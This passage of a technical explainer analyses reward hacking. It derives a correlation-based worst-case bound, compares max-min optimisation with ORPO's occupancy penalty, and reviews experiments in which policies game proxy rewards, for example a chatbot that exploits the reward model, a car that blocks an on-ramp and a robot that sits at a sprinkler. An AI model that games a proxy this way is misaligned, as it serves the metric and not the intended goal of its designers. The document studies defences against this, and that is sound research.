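The proof of ORPO's bound split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. Here it is easier to split the normalised true reward $Z$:

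$$Z=r\tilde Z+W$$

Under the reference policy, the remainder $W$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ and is uncorrelated with the proxy. All rewards in the set share the term $r\tilde Z$ and differ only in $W$.

Let $p$ be the new policy's gain in proxy return, in standard deviations of the proxy. Its gain in true return is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]=r\,p+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(L-1)\,W\big]$$

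where $L$ is the density ratio. The same kind of split works for $L-1$, which measures how much more or less often the new policy visits each pair:

$$L-1=p\,\tilde Z+G$$

The term $p\tilde Z$ is the part of the shift that is proportional to the proxy score, and $G$ is whatever is left. Under the reference policy, $G$ has mean 0, is uncorrelated with the proxy, and has variance $\chi^2-p^2$, with $\chi^2$ short for $\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})$. Since $W$ is also uncorrelated with the proxy, $p\tilde Z$ drops out of the average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits what remains:

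$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[G\,W]\ \ge\ -\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,(\chi^2-p^2)}$$

The two sides are equal when $W$ is a negative multiple of $G$. That gives the worst-case reward,

$$Z^*=r\tilde Z-\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}}\,\big(L-1-p\tilde Z\big)$$

which is low on behavior that the new policy has increased by more than the proxy scores account for. The lowest possible gain is

$$\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}_{\text{corr}}}\ \frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{V}\ =\ r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$$

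This is the closed form in Equation 9 of Liu and colleagues, apart from the constants $M$ and $V$. Their Theorem 1 shows that the true gain is at least this large if the true reward is in the set and the coverage condition holds. Nobody could prove a better guarantee from the correlation alone, because some reward in the set attains the minimum.

Liu and colleagues derive the formula less directly, using one Lagrange multiplier for each of the three conditions. That method normally relies on the set of candidates being convex, so that the average of two candidates is also a candidate. The set isn't convex here, because averaging the chatbot's two possible rewards gives $r\tilde Z$, whose variance is 0.85 instead of 1. To show that their solution is still the minimum, they note that the mean and the correlation fix two coordinates of the reward, and that the remaining coordinates lie on a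 sphere, where a linear function has one minimum, one maximum and no other stationary points.

Much earlier work on robust reinforcement learning lets the reward in each state vary separately, so every state can take its worst value at once. The correlation condition constrains the rewards of different states jointly. For example, neither of the chatbot's possible rewards is low for both good answers and exploits. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason their worst case is less pessimistic than the usual kind.

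### How the two objectives differ

Dividing the closed form by $r$, which is positive, doesn't change which policy maximises it. In units of the proxy's standard deviation, the two training objectives are then

$$\text{max-min:}\quad p-\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}\qquad\qquad\text{ORPO:}\quad p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

ORPO penalises the whole departure from the reference policy. The max-min objective exempts the part proportional to the proxy score, because that part has the same value under every reward in the set, and penalises the rest more heavily than ORPO does. As $r$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the max-min penalty coefficient falls from 9.9 to 0.48, while ORPO's falls only from 0.99 to 0.44. Liu and colleagues point out that varying $r$ in ORPO's formula therefore changes its policies very little.

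A little geometry shows how the two guarantees are related. Treat functions of state and action as vectors, and take the dot product of two functions to be their average product under the reference policy. The shift $L-1$ then has length $D=\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the normalised proxy and true reward both have length 1. Let $a$ be the angle between the shift and the proxy, and $b$ the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Then

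$$\cos a=\frac pD,\qquad \cos b=r$$

The gain in true return is $D$ times the cosine of the angle between the shift and the true reward. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy from the shift, so the two angles add up, and the gain is $D\cos(a+b)$. Expanding the cosine gives $D\cos a\cos b-D\sin a\sin b$, which is the closed form again, since $D\sin a=\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$ and $\sin b=\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Substituting the same angles into ORPO's bound gives

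$$D\,\frac{\cos a-\sin b}{\cos b}$$

This is positive when $\cos a>\sin b$, which means that $a+b$ is less than 90 degrees. The max-min guarantee, $D\cos(a+b)$, is positive in exactly the same case. Either way, the condition is

$$\frac pD>\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

A designer who only wants to know whether the correlation guarantees an improvement over the reference policy gets the same answer from both methods. With the chatbot's correlation of 0.92, $b$ is about 22 degrees, so both show that the correlation guarantees an improvement for any shift within about 68 degrees of the proxy.

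They disagree about how large the improvement is. Subtracting ORPO's bound from the exact worst case leaves

$$D\tan b\,\big(1-\sin(a+b)\big)$$

which is never negative. For a policy that differs from the reference policy, it is zero only if the correlation is perfect or if $a+b$ is exactly 90 degrees, where both guarantees are zero. For a shift exactly proportional to the proxy score, where $a=0$, the true gain is at least $rD$. At a correlation of 0.5 that is $0.5D$, nearly twice the $0.27D$ that ORPO's bound gives. The difference varies from policy to policy, which is why the two objectives can rank policies differently.

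Karwowski and colleagues also used angles between rewards, but gave every state-action pair the same weight. In this derivation, each pair's weight is proportional to how often the reference policy visits it, so the angle $b$ follows directly from the correlation.

ORPO's objective is the exact worst case for a different uncertainty set, which consists of all rewards that differ from the normalised proxy by an error with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Liu and colleagues remark that, under certain assumptions, the objective is a special case of an earlier max-min formulation, and the set follows from that formulation's derivation. Every reward in the correlation set belongs to ORPO's set once it is multiplied by $r$. But ORPO's set also contains rewards with a different variance, and guarding against those makes the bound looser.

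A tighter bound doesn't supply missing information. In the earlier example with unanswerable prompts, the correlation was 0.5, so $a$ and $b$ are both 60 degrees, and no policy that ORPO could reach had a positive guarantee. For a chatbot that always gives good answers to the answerable prompts, the exact worst case is −0.41, compared with ORPO's bound of −0.60. This worst case occurs under the example's alternative reward, which is higher for poor answers than for good ones. The max-min objective therefore also leaves the reference policy unchanged.

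### The chatbot under the new objective

Only two rewards fit the evidence, so the chatbot's worst case is the lower of two numbers. The table gives each policy's gain in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Policy | Share of exploits | ORPO's bound | Gain if exploits are bad | Gain if exploits are excellent | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a good answer | 0% | 0.59 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
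| Best under max-min | 3.9% | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Best under ORPO | 7.6% | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Best for the proxy alone | 100% | −1.01 | −0.99 | 6.28 | −0.99 |

The max-min policy never gives a poor answer and exploits 3.9 percent of the time, about half as often as ORPO's policy with its theoretical coefficient but nearly four times as often as the reference policy. At that rate, its gain is 0.93 whether exploits are excellent or bad. Exploiting less often would lower the gain if exploits are excellent, and exploiting more often would lower it if they are bad.

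This policy's shift is proportional to the normalised proxy score. Its density ratios equal $1+p\tilde Z$ with $p=1.01$, which gives 0 for poor answers, 1.94 for good ones and 3.88 for exploits. The chatbot can't move further in this direction because the probability of a poor answer is already zero.

Max-min optimisation therefore reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. Someone who read a single exploit could determine which reward is right, and the best policy would then be either to always give good answers or to always exploit, depending on which it is.

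Averaging over the rewards in the set as if each were equally likely, instead of planning for the worst one, would remove all protection against reward hacking. That average is $rp$, which is highest when the proxy is highest, so an extreme proxy score would be no more suspicious than an ordinary one. For the chatbot, always exploiting has the best average gain, 2.64.

But the worst case can be very unlikely. Suppose there are 1,002 kinds of outcome, and again every reward in the set is equally likely. The remainder $W$ then points in a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, and its typical effect on a given policy's return is about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 3 percent, of its worst effect. The full loss occurs only if the true reward differs from the proxy in exactly the direction in which this policy has moved. Real proxy errors aren't random like this, and training tends to find the ones that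 raise the score.

### Rewards built from known features

Liu and colleagues shrink the set by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_j\theta_j\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

In traffic, the features $\phi_j$ could be speed, smooth acceleration and headway (the distance between cars). The designer doesn't know the weights $\theta_j$, except that none is negative, so they know which direction is good for each feature but not how the features trade off. The mean, variance and correlation conditions still apply.

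The chatbot example shows how much it can help to know the sign of one weight. Suppose that exploits are extremely long responses, and that the designer uses two features, correctness and brevity. Correctness is 1 for a good answer and 0 otherwise. Brevity is 0 for an exploit and 1 otherwise. (Subtracting each feature's average under the reference policy satisfies the mean condition.) If exploits are bad, the weights are 2.00 on correctness and 0 on brevity. If exploits are excellent, they are 1.56 and −7.12. The rule against negative weights excludes the second pair, because a designer who is sure that length never makes a response better can't also believe that the extremely long responses are the best ones. That leaves only one reward, and the best policy is to give good answers every time, with a guaranteed gain of 1.01. But if length turned out to be valuable, the true reward would lie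 outside the set and the guarantee would no longer hold.

With non-negative weights the worst case no longer has a simple formula, partly because features overlap. Cars that drive faster may also keep a larger headway, so the effect of one weight depends on the others. The method first removes the overlap by whitening the features. Let $Q$ be the matrix of the features' average products under the reference policy, so that $Q_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\phi_i\phi_j]$. The new features

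$$\tilde\phi=Q^{-1/2}\phi$$

each have an average square of 1, and the average product of any two of them is 0. The worst-case weights on these features can then be found one at a time:

$$\tilde\theta_j=\max\left(0,\ \frac{q_j}{2\lambda_3}\right),\qquad q_j=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde\phi_j]-\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde Z\tilde\phi_j]-\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde\phi_j]$$

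Here $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are the multipliers for the correlation, mean and variance conditions, and $\lambda_3$ is negative. A feature therefore gets a positive weight only if $q_j$ is negative, which happens when the new policy scores lower on that feature than the correlation and mean terms account for. Every other feature gets a weight of exactly zero. The program finds the three multipliers numerically, with a standard equation solver. (One of the paper's derivations prints the weight formula with the wrong sign, but the version in its algorithm is correct.)

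Whitening also changes what the rule against negative weights means. Liu and colleagues first require the weights on the original features to be non-negative, but after whitening they apply the requirement to the weights on the whitened features instead. These conditions differ unless the original features never overlapped. Take two features with an average square of 1 and an average product of 0.6. A weight of 1 on the first whitened feature and 0 on the second corresponds to original weights of about 1.19 and −0.40, so the set now includes a reward that the designer had ruled out. If the average product is −0.6, original weights of 1 and 0 become about 0.95 and −0.32 after whitening, so the set excludes a reward that the designer had considered possible. The second error is more serious because the computed worst case may then be too optimistic.

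### What the worst-case weights reveal

The linear version also produces a short list of weights that a person can read. A large weight marks a feature on which the policy would do badly if the designer turned out to care about it a lot. Liu and colleagues suggest using the weights to find weak points in a proxy and revise it.

Their own traffic results show how hard the weights are to interpret. During training, the weight on acceleration rose as high as 2, while that on headway stayed below 0.05 and settled near zero. They concluded that aggressive acceleration was probably the main way to exploit the proxy. But when they computed the worst-case weights for the finished policy, headway had the largest, at 0.76, followed by speed at 0.64 and acceleration at 0.07. They concluded from these weights, and similar ones for other policies, that headway was the feature most exposed to reward hacking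 and that acceleration might be fairly safe.

They don't reconcile the two conclusions. The difference may come from scale. If a feature's values are doubled, it needs only half the weight to have the same effect, and whitening also rescales and mixes the features. Raw weights are therefore a poor guide to which feature matters more, unless the features are on a common scale. The weights also depend on the policy. In the pandemic simulator they swung back and forth through all 260 rounds of training, so the weights from one round might not hold in the next.

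The method needs much more computation when there are many features. With $d$ features, $Q$ has $d^2$ entries, and computing $Q^{-1/2}$ takes time proportional to $d^3$. This is trivial for the three features of the traffic proxy. For 10,000 features, the matrix has 100 million entries, and each round of training needs on the order of a trillion operations. A common shortcut is to discard the directions in which the features vary least, which correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of $Q$. But whitening divides by the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the smallest ones have the largest effect, and Liu and colleagues warn that dropping them could badly distort the worst-case reward.

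$Q$ must also be invertible. If human drivers always changed speed and headway in fixed proportion, it would be impossible to tell from their data a reward for speed from a reward for headway. Liu and colleagues checked that $Q$ was invertible in their traffic and pandemic experiments. A more flexible reward, such as a neural network, would not have the quick solution, so training would have to alternate between improving the policy and searching for a worse reward.

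### The training loop

Training with the general version, which does not use features, starts by calculating the proxy's mean and standard deviation from recordings of the reference policy. Each round then has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its states, actions and proxy rewards.
2. Estimate the density ratio with a discriminator, as ORPO does, or by counting visits if the environment is small and discrete. Compute the chi-squared divergence from it.
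3. Normalise the recorded proxy rewards and average them to get $p$.
4. Update the policy with PPO to raise the closed-form worst case.

Differentiating the closed form with respect to the occupancy measure gives the worst-case reward $Z^*$, up to a constant. Updating the policy on the closed form is then the same as updating it on the worst-case reward for the current policy, so the loop doesn't need a separate search for that reward.

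In the chatbot, this reward changes abruptly. Suppose training has already eliminated poor answers. If 2 percent of responses are exploits, their density ratio is 2, below the 3.8 that their proxy score accounts for. In the worst case, exploits are then excellent, so the update makes them more common. At 7.6 percent, their density ratio is 7.6, above the 4.1 that their proxy score accounts for. In the worst case, exploits are now bad, so the update makes them rarer. The best policy lies at the point where the worst case switches, and training with fixed-size steps would tend to jump back and forth across it.

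Squaring a noisy estimate of $p$ gives too high a value for $p^2$ on average. If $p$ is 1 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average square is 1.09. An inflated $p^2$ would make the penalty too small. Liu and colleagues avoid this by multiplying estimates from two independent batches of recordings, which gives the right value on average. Taking the square root of $\chi^2-p^2$ afterwards brings back some bias. Noise can also make the estimated difference negative, though the true difference never is.

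The linear version adds the whitening step and the search for the multipliers, then trains the policy on the resulting weighted sum of features. It estimates averages under the reference policy from the current policy's recordings, multiplying each entry by $\mu_{\text{ref}}/\mu_\pi$. This works only if the current policy still visits everything the reference policy visits, the reverse of the coverage condition. A chatbot that has stopped giving poor answers no longer produces data about them, even though they made up almost half of the reference policy's responses. Computing these averages from the reference policy's recordings would avoid the problem.

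### What the convergence result claims

Liu and colleagues state that the general algorithm converges at a rate of

$$O\big(1/T+1/N+n^{-1/4}\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of training rounds, $N$ is the number of samples in each policy update and $n$ is the number of samples used to train the discriminator. The quantity that shrinks at this rate is the average squared gradient of the objective, at a round picked at random. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy network no longer help much. It doesn't mean that the policy is close to the best one.

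There is some reason to hope for more. The worst-case return is a minimum of linear functions of the occupancy measure, so it is concave in that measure and any local maximum is also global, as with the objective of Karwowski and colleagues. But training adjusts the parameters of a neural network, and the theorem doesn't show that the return is concave in those parameters.

The proof also relies on strong assumptions. The reference policy has to visit every state-action pair with some minimum frequency, the density ratio must stay within fixed limits, and the discriminator must be able to represent that ratio exactly. Liu and colleagues also treat the multipliers in the worst-case reward as constants, although these change whenever the policy does. One constant in the proof grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}$. It is infinite for the chatbot's best policy, where $\chi^2=p^2$, and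 for the reference policy, where training often starts and both terms are zero.

The factor that multiplies the density-ratio error is also large, because it is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 100 million at the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments outside language modelling. The result describes how the error shrinks as data and training time increase, but a designer can't use it to work out how long to train.

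Theorem 1 doesn't depend on any of this. As with ORPO's bound, a designer can compute the guarantee for the finished policy whether or not training has converged, though the result is only as accurate as the estimates of $L$ and $p$.

Liu and colleagues found it hard to derive a convergence rate for the linear version. They instead cite a general result on problems in which one side can always find its exact best reply, and conclude that the policy approaches a point where the gradient is small. This argument assumes that the program finds the exact worst-case weights in every round, but in practice it solves for them numerically from sampled data.

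## What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO, and Liu and colleagues tested max-min optimisation, on the same five tasks, four of which use simulators and one of which trains a language model. Training on the proxy alone leads to reward hacking in all five, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the simulators' training settings to ensure it. The experiments therefore measure how well a method prevents reward hacking, not how common it is.

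### The five tasks

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | Short commutes | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Few infections, mild and steady restrictions | The same, plus low political cost | Imitates hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used |
| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Low health risk for the patient | Imitates a standard insulin controller |
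| Tomato watering | Watered tomatoes, plus a large bonus at a sprinkler | Watered tomatoes | Trained on the true reward, then made to act at random 10 percent of the time |
| Language model | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | A fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters |

In the traffic experiment, a policy hacks the proxy reward by blocking the on-ramp. The proxy and true rewards both include smooth acceleration and headway. The only difference is that the proxy uses speed instead of commute time.

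In the pandemic task, the program sets the level of lockdown based on test results. The true reward gives political cost the same weight as infections, while the proxy leaves political cost out.

The glucose task is based on a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved.

The tomato task is a small grid in which a robot waters plants. A sprinkler stands at the end of a narrow passage, and from there every tomato looks watered to the robot's sensors. A robot that stays there gets a high proxy reward without watering any plants.

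The language model experiment uses the larger reward model's scores as the true reward, with no human judging the results, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

### ORPO and the alternatives

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties on the policy's action probabilities, state occupancy, and state-action occupancy. They trained five times with each penalty at each of several strengths. The table gives the median true return at the best strength, with traffic and glucose returns in thousands.

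| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
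| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on state-action pairs | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

A penalty on occupancy gave the best result in each simulator. The glucose task supports the theory most clearly. Laidlaw and colleagues tried the penalty on actions with 21 combinations of divergence and strength, and none produced a median return above the reference policy's. The chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs closed 86 percent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

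Results in the other simulators matched the theory less closely. In the pandemic task, the KL penalty on states did better than either chi-squared penalty on occupancy, although theory favors chi-squared. Its margin over chi-squared on states is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.15). More disappointingly, even the best penalty covered only 21 percent of the distance to the policy trained on the true reward.

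In traffic, penalising actions covered 73 percent of the distance, nearly as much as the 84 percent for penalising state-action pairs. Penalising states alone with chi-squared barely improved on the reference policy. This may be because the guarantee for states alone requires rewards that ignore the action, whereas both traffic rewards include acceleration, which is the car's action. KL on states had a good median, but the standard deviation across its five runs was 22.6 in the same units as the median, so at least one run must have failed badly.

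ORPO did better on the tomato task than training on the true reward did, so the last row of the table isn't an upper limit. The reference policy may explain this. It was made by adding random actions to a policy trained on the true reward, so a penalty for departing from it steers training toward good watering. An agent could gain a lot by copying the reference policy without its random actions. Designers who had such a policy would rarely need a proxy reward.

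The language model task can't compare action penalties with occupancy penalties, because the two are identical for single responses, but it does compare divergences. Chi-squared raised the median by 0.57 and KL by 0.44, and results varied less between runs with chi-squared. The 8-billion-parameter reward model used as the "true" reward is a doubtful standard, because Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack it too. For that reason, the table has no language model trained on it.

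They therefore also asked a different model, GPT-4o-mini, to choose between answers from the trained model and the reference policy. With chi-squared, the trained model won a median of 52.8 percent of comparisons, with the five runs ranging from 52.0 to 54.0 percent. With KL, the median was 51.5 percent, but one run won only 11.9 percent, a clear case of reward hacking. These results support the claim that chi-squared is more dependable, but the improvement is small, since 50 percent would mean no improvement.

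### How much depends on the strength of the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't do, so every penalty in the table looks better than it would in practice. This choice probably doesn't explain chi-squared's advantage, because in the simulators they tried 13 or 14 strengths for KL and only 7 for chi-squared, which gave KL more chances to get a lucky result.

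The full results give a fairer comparison because they show how often a designer without access to the true reward would have done well. For the language model, chi-squared beat the reference policy at every strength tested, from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range. KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. In the glucose task, however, the two divergences on state-action pairs each worked over a fivefold range.

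A designer could also set the strength from the theory, without using the true reward, by the formula $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The three largest strengths tested in each simulator were 0.2, 0.5 and 1 times $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, which are large enough for correlations of at least 0.98, at least 0.87 and any positive value, respectively. With the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs, the median policy beat the reference policy in ten of these twelve cases.

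One of the two exceptions, in the pandemic task, was small (−12.34 against −12.26). In the other, at the largest strength in the glucose task, the median return was −113.3, far below the reference policy's −72.6. In theory, a policy that maximises the objective at this strength can't be worse than the reference policy as long as the correlation is positive, and training started from the reference policy. Most likely, either training didn't maximise the objective, or the discriminator's estimates and the limits placed on them made the penalty inaccurate.

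Performance can collapse suddenly when the penalty is weaker than the theoretical range. In the traffic experiment, the best penalty strength was 0.00004. At half that strength, the median was still good, at −1.35, but the standard deviation rose to 30. At a quarter, the median was −54, nearly as bad as with no penalty.

The best penalty strength was $0.2\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ in traffic, glucose and tomato watering, and $0.02\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ in the pandemic task. Unless the proxies had correlations of 0.98 or more, the best policies came from penalties too weak for the theorem to guarantee anything in advance, so the guarantee doesn't explain why ORPO worked in these cases.

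### Max-min policies and their true returns

Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies on all five tasks and retrained ORPO for comparison, using its published code and reference policies. They also ran ORPO with a more thoroughly trained discriminator to separate the effect of better density ratios from that of the new objective. For the language model, they added an ensemble that averages the scores of five 70-million-parameter reward models trained from different random seeds.

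The experiments tested the linear version of max-min only on the traffic and pandemic tasks, because the proxy reward in the glucose and language model tasks has a single feature and the tomato reward has no natural features.

The table gives true returns, with proxy returns in brackets. True returns for glucose are in thousands. Liu and colleagues' reference returns differ from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, most of all in traffic, so individual numbers in the two tables are not directly comparable.

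| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −1,004 (1,474) | −12.01 (−12.01) | −79.7 (−118) | 5.96 (6.37) | 15.97 (−0.29) |
| ORPO | −666 (1,543) | −12.84 (−10.61) | −49.7 (−68) | 9.10 (9.10) | 16.51 (−0.23) |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 (1,501) | −11.06 (−11.06) | −48.3 (−60) | 7.96 (7.96) | – |
| Max-min | −750 (1,547) | −11.01 (−11.01) | −48.2 (−66) | 8.24 (8.24) | 16.32 (−0.21) |
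| Linear max-min | −675 (1,522) | −9.90 (−5.93) | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | – | – | – | – | 16.12 (−0.17) |

The ORPO row comes from a second group's partial replication. ORPO again beat the reference policy in four tasks, and its gain on the language model (0.54) nearly matched the original 0.57. It failed in the pandemic task, where the proxy reward rose but the true return fell below the reference policy's, which is reward hacking by Definition 4.2.

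Unlike ORPO, max-min beat the reference policy in all five tasks. But ORPO had the higher true return in traffic, tomato watering and the language model task. This is roughly what one would expect, since max-min guards against the worst of the many true rewards that the correlation allows, and each test used only one of them.

The better discriminator accounts for much of the difference between max-min and ordinary ORPO. It alone was enough to fix ORPO's failure in the pandemic task, and it brought ORPO's returns practically level with max-min's there and in glucose. Max-min was ahead by about 6 percent in traffic and 4 percent in tomato watering. In those two tasks, however, training the discriminator more thoroughly lowered ORPO's true return.

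In the pandemic experiment, the proxy and true reward differ only by the political cost, so a policy with equal returns on both incurred none. This was true of the reference policy, max-min and ORPO with the better discriminator. Ordinary ORPO incurred political costs that outweighed its other gains. The linear version incurred even more, about 4 points, but it reduced the other costs by about 6 and had the best true return. Its training never included political cost, so this result may be partly luck. It also falls far short of the −2.65 that Laidlaw and colleagues reached by training on the true reward.

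The ensemble had the highest proxy return on the language model and the smallest true gain, 0.15. Averaging the five models did not remove any errors they shared. Liu and colleagues point out that an ensemble could also supply the proxy for max-min training, so the two approaches can be combined.

### Worst-case returns

Liu and colleagues' main claim is about each policy's worst-case return, which they estimated as the lowest return the policy could get under any reward with the assumed correlation with the proxy.

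| Training | Traffic ($r=0.3$) | Pandemic ($r=0.7$) | Glucose ($r=0.9$) | Tomatoes ($r=0.4$) | Language model ($r=0.4$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.51 | −1.84 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −13,500 | −4,460,000 | −8.8 | −1.09 | – |
| Max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −1.37 | −0.10 |
| Linear max-min | −11,900 | −682,000 | – | – | – |

Max-min has a much higher worst-case reward than ORPO in the traffic and pandemic tasks, and leads by a smaller margin in the glucose and language model tasks. Max-min training tries to maximise worst-case reward, while ORPO has a different objective, so the ranking mostly confirms that the training worked and isn't independent evidence that max-min policies are safer.

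The signs of the worst-case scores matter more than their ranking. The reference policy scores zero, because the scores measure gains and losses relative to it. Every policy in the table, including max-min, has a negative score, so each does worse than the reference policy under some reward with the assumed correlation. The theorem therefore guarantees no improvement for any of them, but in practice their true returns nearly always improved.

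The negative scores also mean that training didn't find the best policy under its own objective, since the reference policy would have scored higher. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments, training started from that policy and ended with a lower score. Noisy density ratios may be responsible, and so may the square root in the penalty, which has an infinite slope at the reference policy.

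Some of the scores are too extreme to take literally. Under the closed form, ORPO's score of −5.3 million in the pandemic task requires an average density ratio of about 55 trillion under the new policy. A round of training in that task records only 3,860 steps, so the figure must come from the discriminator's extrapolation. Liu and colleagues also describe the discriminator's outputs in this task as small, which is hard to reconcile with so large a ratio.

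The traffic scores have a related problem, which is that they don't fit the closed form. Liu and colleagues evaluated the max-min policy trained at $r=0.3$ under four correlations and got −2,795 at 0.1, −268 at 0.3, −82 at 0.5 and −22 at 0.9. A single policy has one proxy gain and one divergence, and no pair of values for them produces all four scores. The first two scores would imply about +2,400 at 0.5, rather than −82. The corresponding tomato scores fit the formula closely. Visits in the tomato grid can be counted directly, which suggests that the mismatch in traffic comes from the estimated density ratios.

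#### Behavior that the reference policy never showed

The correlation does not limit rewards for state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded trajectories containing such pairs from the worst-case scores and reported the share of time spent on unseen pairs separately. In traffic, this share was 0.038 percent for ORPO, 0.018 percent with the better discriminator, and zero for both max-min versions. The exclusion thus favors ORPO, but max-min still scores higher.

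The tomato-watering results are less favourable to max-min. ORPO with the better discriminator has the best worst-case score, −1.09 against −1.37 for max-min, but it spends 0.0031 percent of its time on unseen pairs, compared with 0.0010 percent for max-min. Liu and colleagues argue that max-min is more robust once unseen pairs are counted. That would be true only if the reward for an unseen pair were below about −13,500 on the normalised scale, which is hard to imagine in a task whose true reward counts watered tomatoes.

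In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no unseen pairs for any policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them.

#### When the reward is a sum of features

The linear version assumes a much smaller set of rewards, so its worst case is milder. With the proxy's own features, its worst-case score was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. These were the only positive scores in the comparison, and so the only guaranteed improvements. On the same test, general max-min scored −0.06 and −1.11, and ORPO scored −0.69 and −2.41.

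Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with the features of the true reward, replacing speed with commute time in traffic and adding political cost in the pandemic task. The linear version's scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee disappeared. General max-min's scores stayed the same, so it was now slightly ahead in traffic but still well behind in the pandemic task. Assuming the right features helps a lot, but a designer who leaves one out can't tell from the score.

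The pandemic test also gives some support to reading the worst-case weights. The weight on political cost was 0.95 for ORPO and 0.97 for linear max-min, the two policies that incurred political costs, and zero for the two policies that incurred none. The weights correctly indicated the proxy's flaw, but only after someone had added political cost to the list of features.

### Returns under a thousand sampled rewards

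A worst-case score depends on a single reward that may be very unlikely. Liu and colleagues therefore also drew 1,000 sets of weights for the true reward's features at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. They kept the policies fixed and calculated the average and spread of each policy's returns.

General max-min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The linear version was best in traffic at a correlation of around 0.3, which it was trained for. In the pandemic task, it was best at correlations between 0.7 and 0.9. The reference policy had the lowest average everywhere. As the correlation fell, the averages moved closer together and the variance grew.

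The average over the sampled rewards is better evidence than the worst-case scores, because max-min training does not optimise against those sampled rewards. But it is a weak test of reward hacking. If all rewards with correlation $r$ are equally likely, their average gain is $r$ times the proxy gain, as derived earlier. A high average can therefore come from a high proxy return alone. The formula also explains why the averages move together as $r$ falls.

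The variance is more informative, but part of it has nothing to do with how the policies behave. Liu and colleagues didn't fix the mean of the sampled rewards, and a reward with a higher mean raises every policy's return equally. Subtracting the reference policy's return from each policy's return under the same reward would have removed this variation.

The tomato-watering test used 20 alternative rewards, made by adding random noise to the proxy. Max-min again had the highest average. ORPO with the better discriminator did worse than ordinary ORPO throughout, although its worst-case score was better. Where a policy went beyond the recorded behavior, the test used the proxy itself as the reward, so it can't detect the exploits that coverage is supposed to prevent.

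### Choosing the correlation for training

ORPO's results depend on the strength of its penalty, and max-min's depend on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 and describe choosing the one with the best worst-case return. This improves on choosing by true return because it doesn't need the true reward.

The published tomato results don't quite match the rule, however.

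| Assumed correlation | True return | Worst-case score | Share of time on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.34 | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 7.79 | −0.72 | 0.22% |
| 0.3 | 7.68 | −0.96 | 0.19% |
| 0.4 (chosen) | 8.24 | −1.37 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 7.38 | −1.21 | 0.22% |
| 0.6 | 6.65 | −1.22 | 0.12% |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | −1.33 | 1.05% |
| 0.8 | 1.02 | −2.86 | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −5.49 | 0.001% |

The worst-case score is best at an assumed correlation of 0.2, but the chosen value is 0.4, which has the highest true return and the least time on unseen pairs. The difference in true return is small here. The worst-case scores aren't strictly comparable, because each is calculated for a different correlation, and a higher correlation allows fewer harmful rewards.

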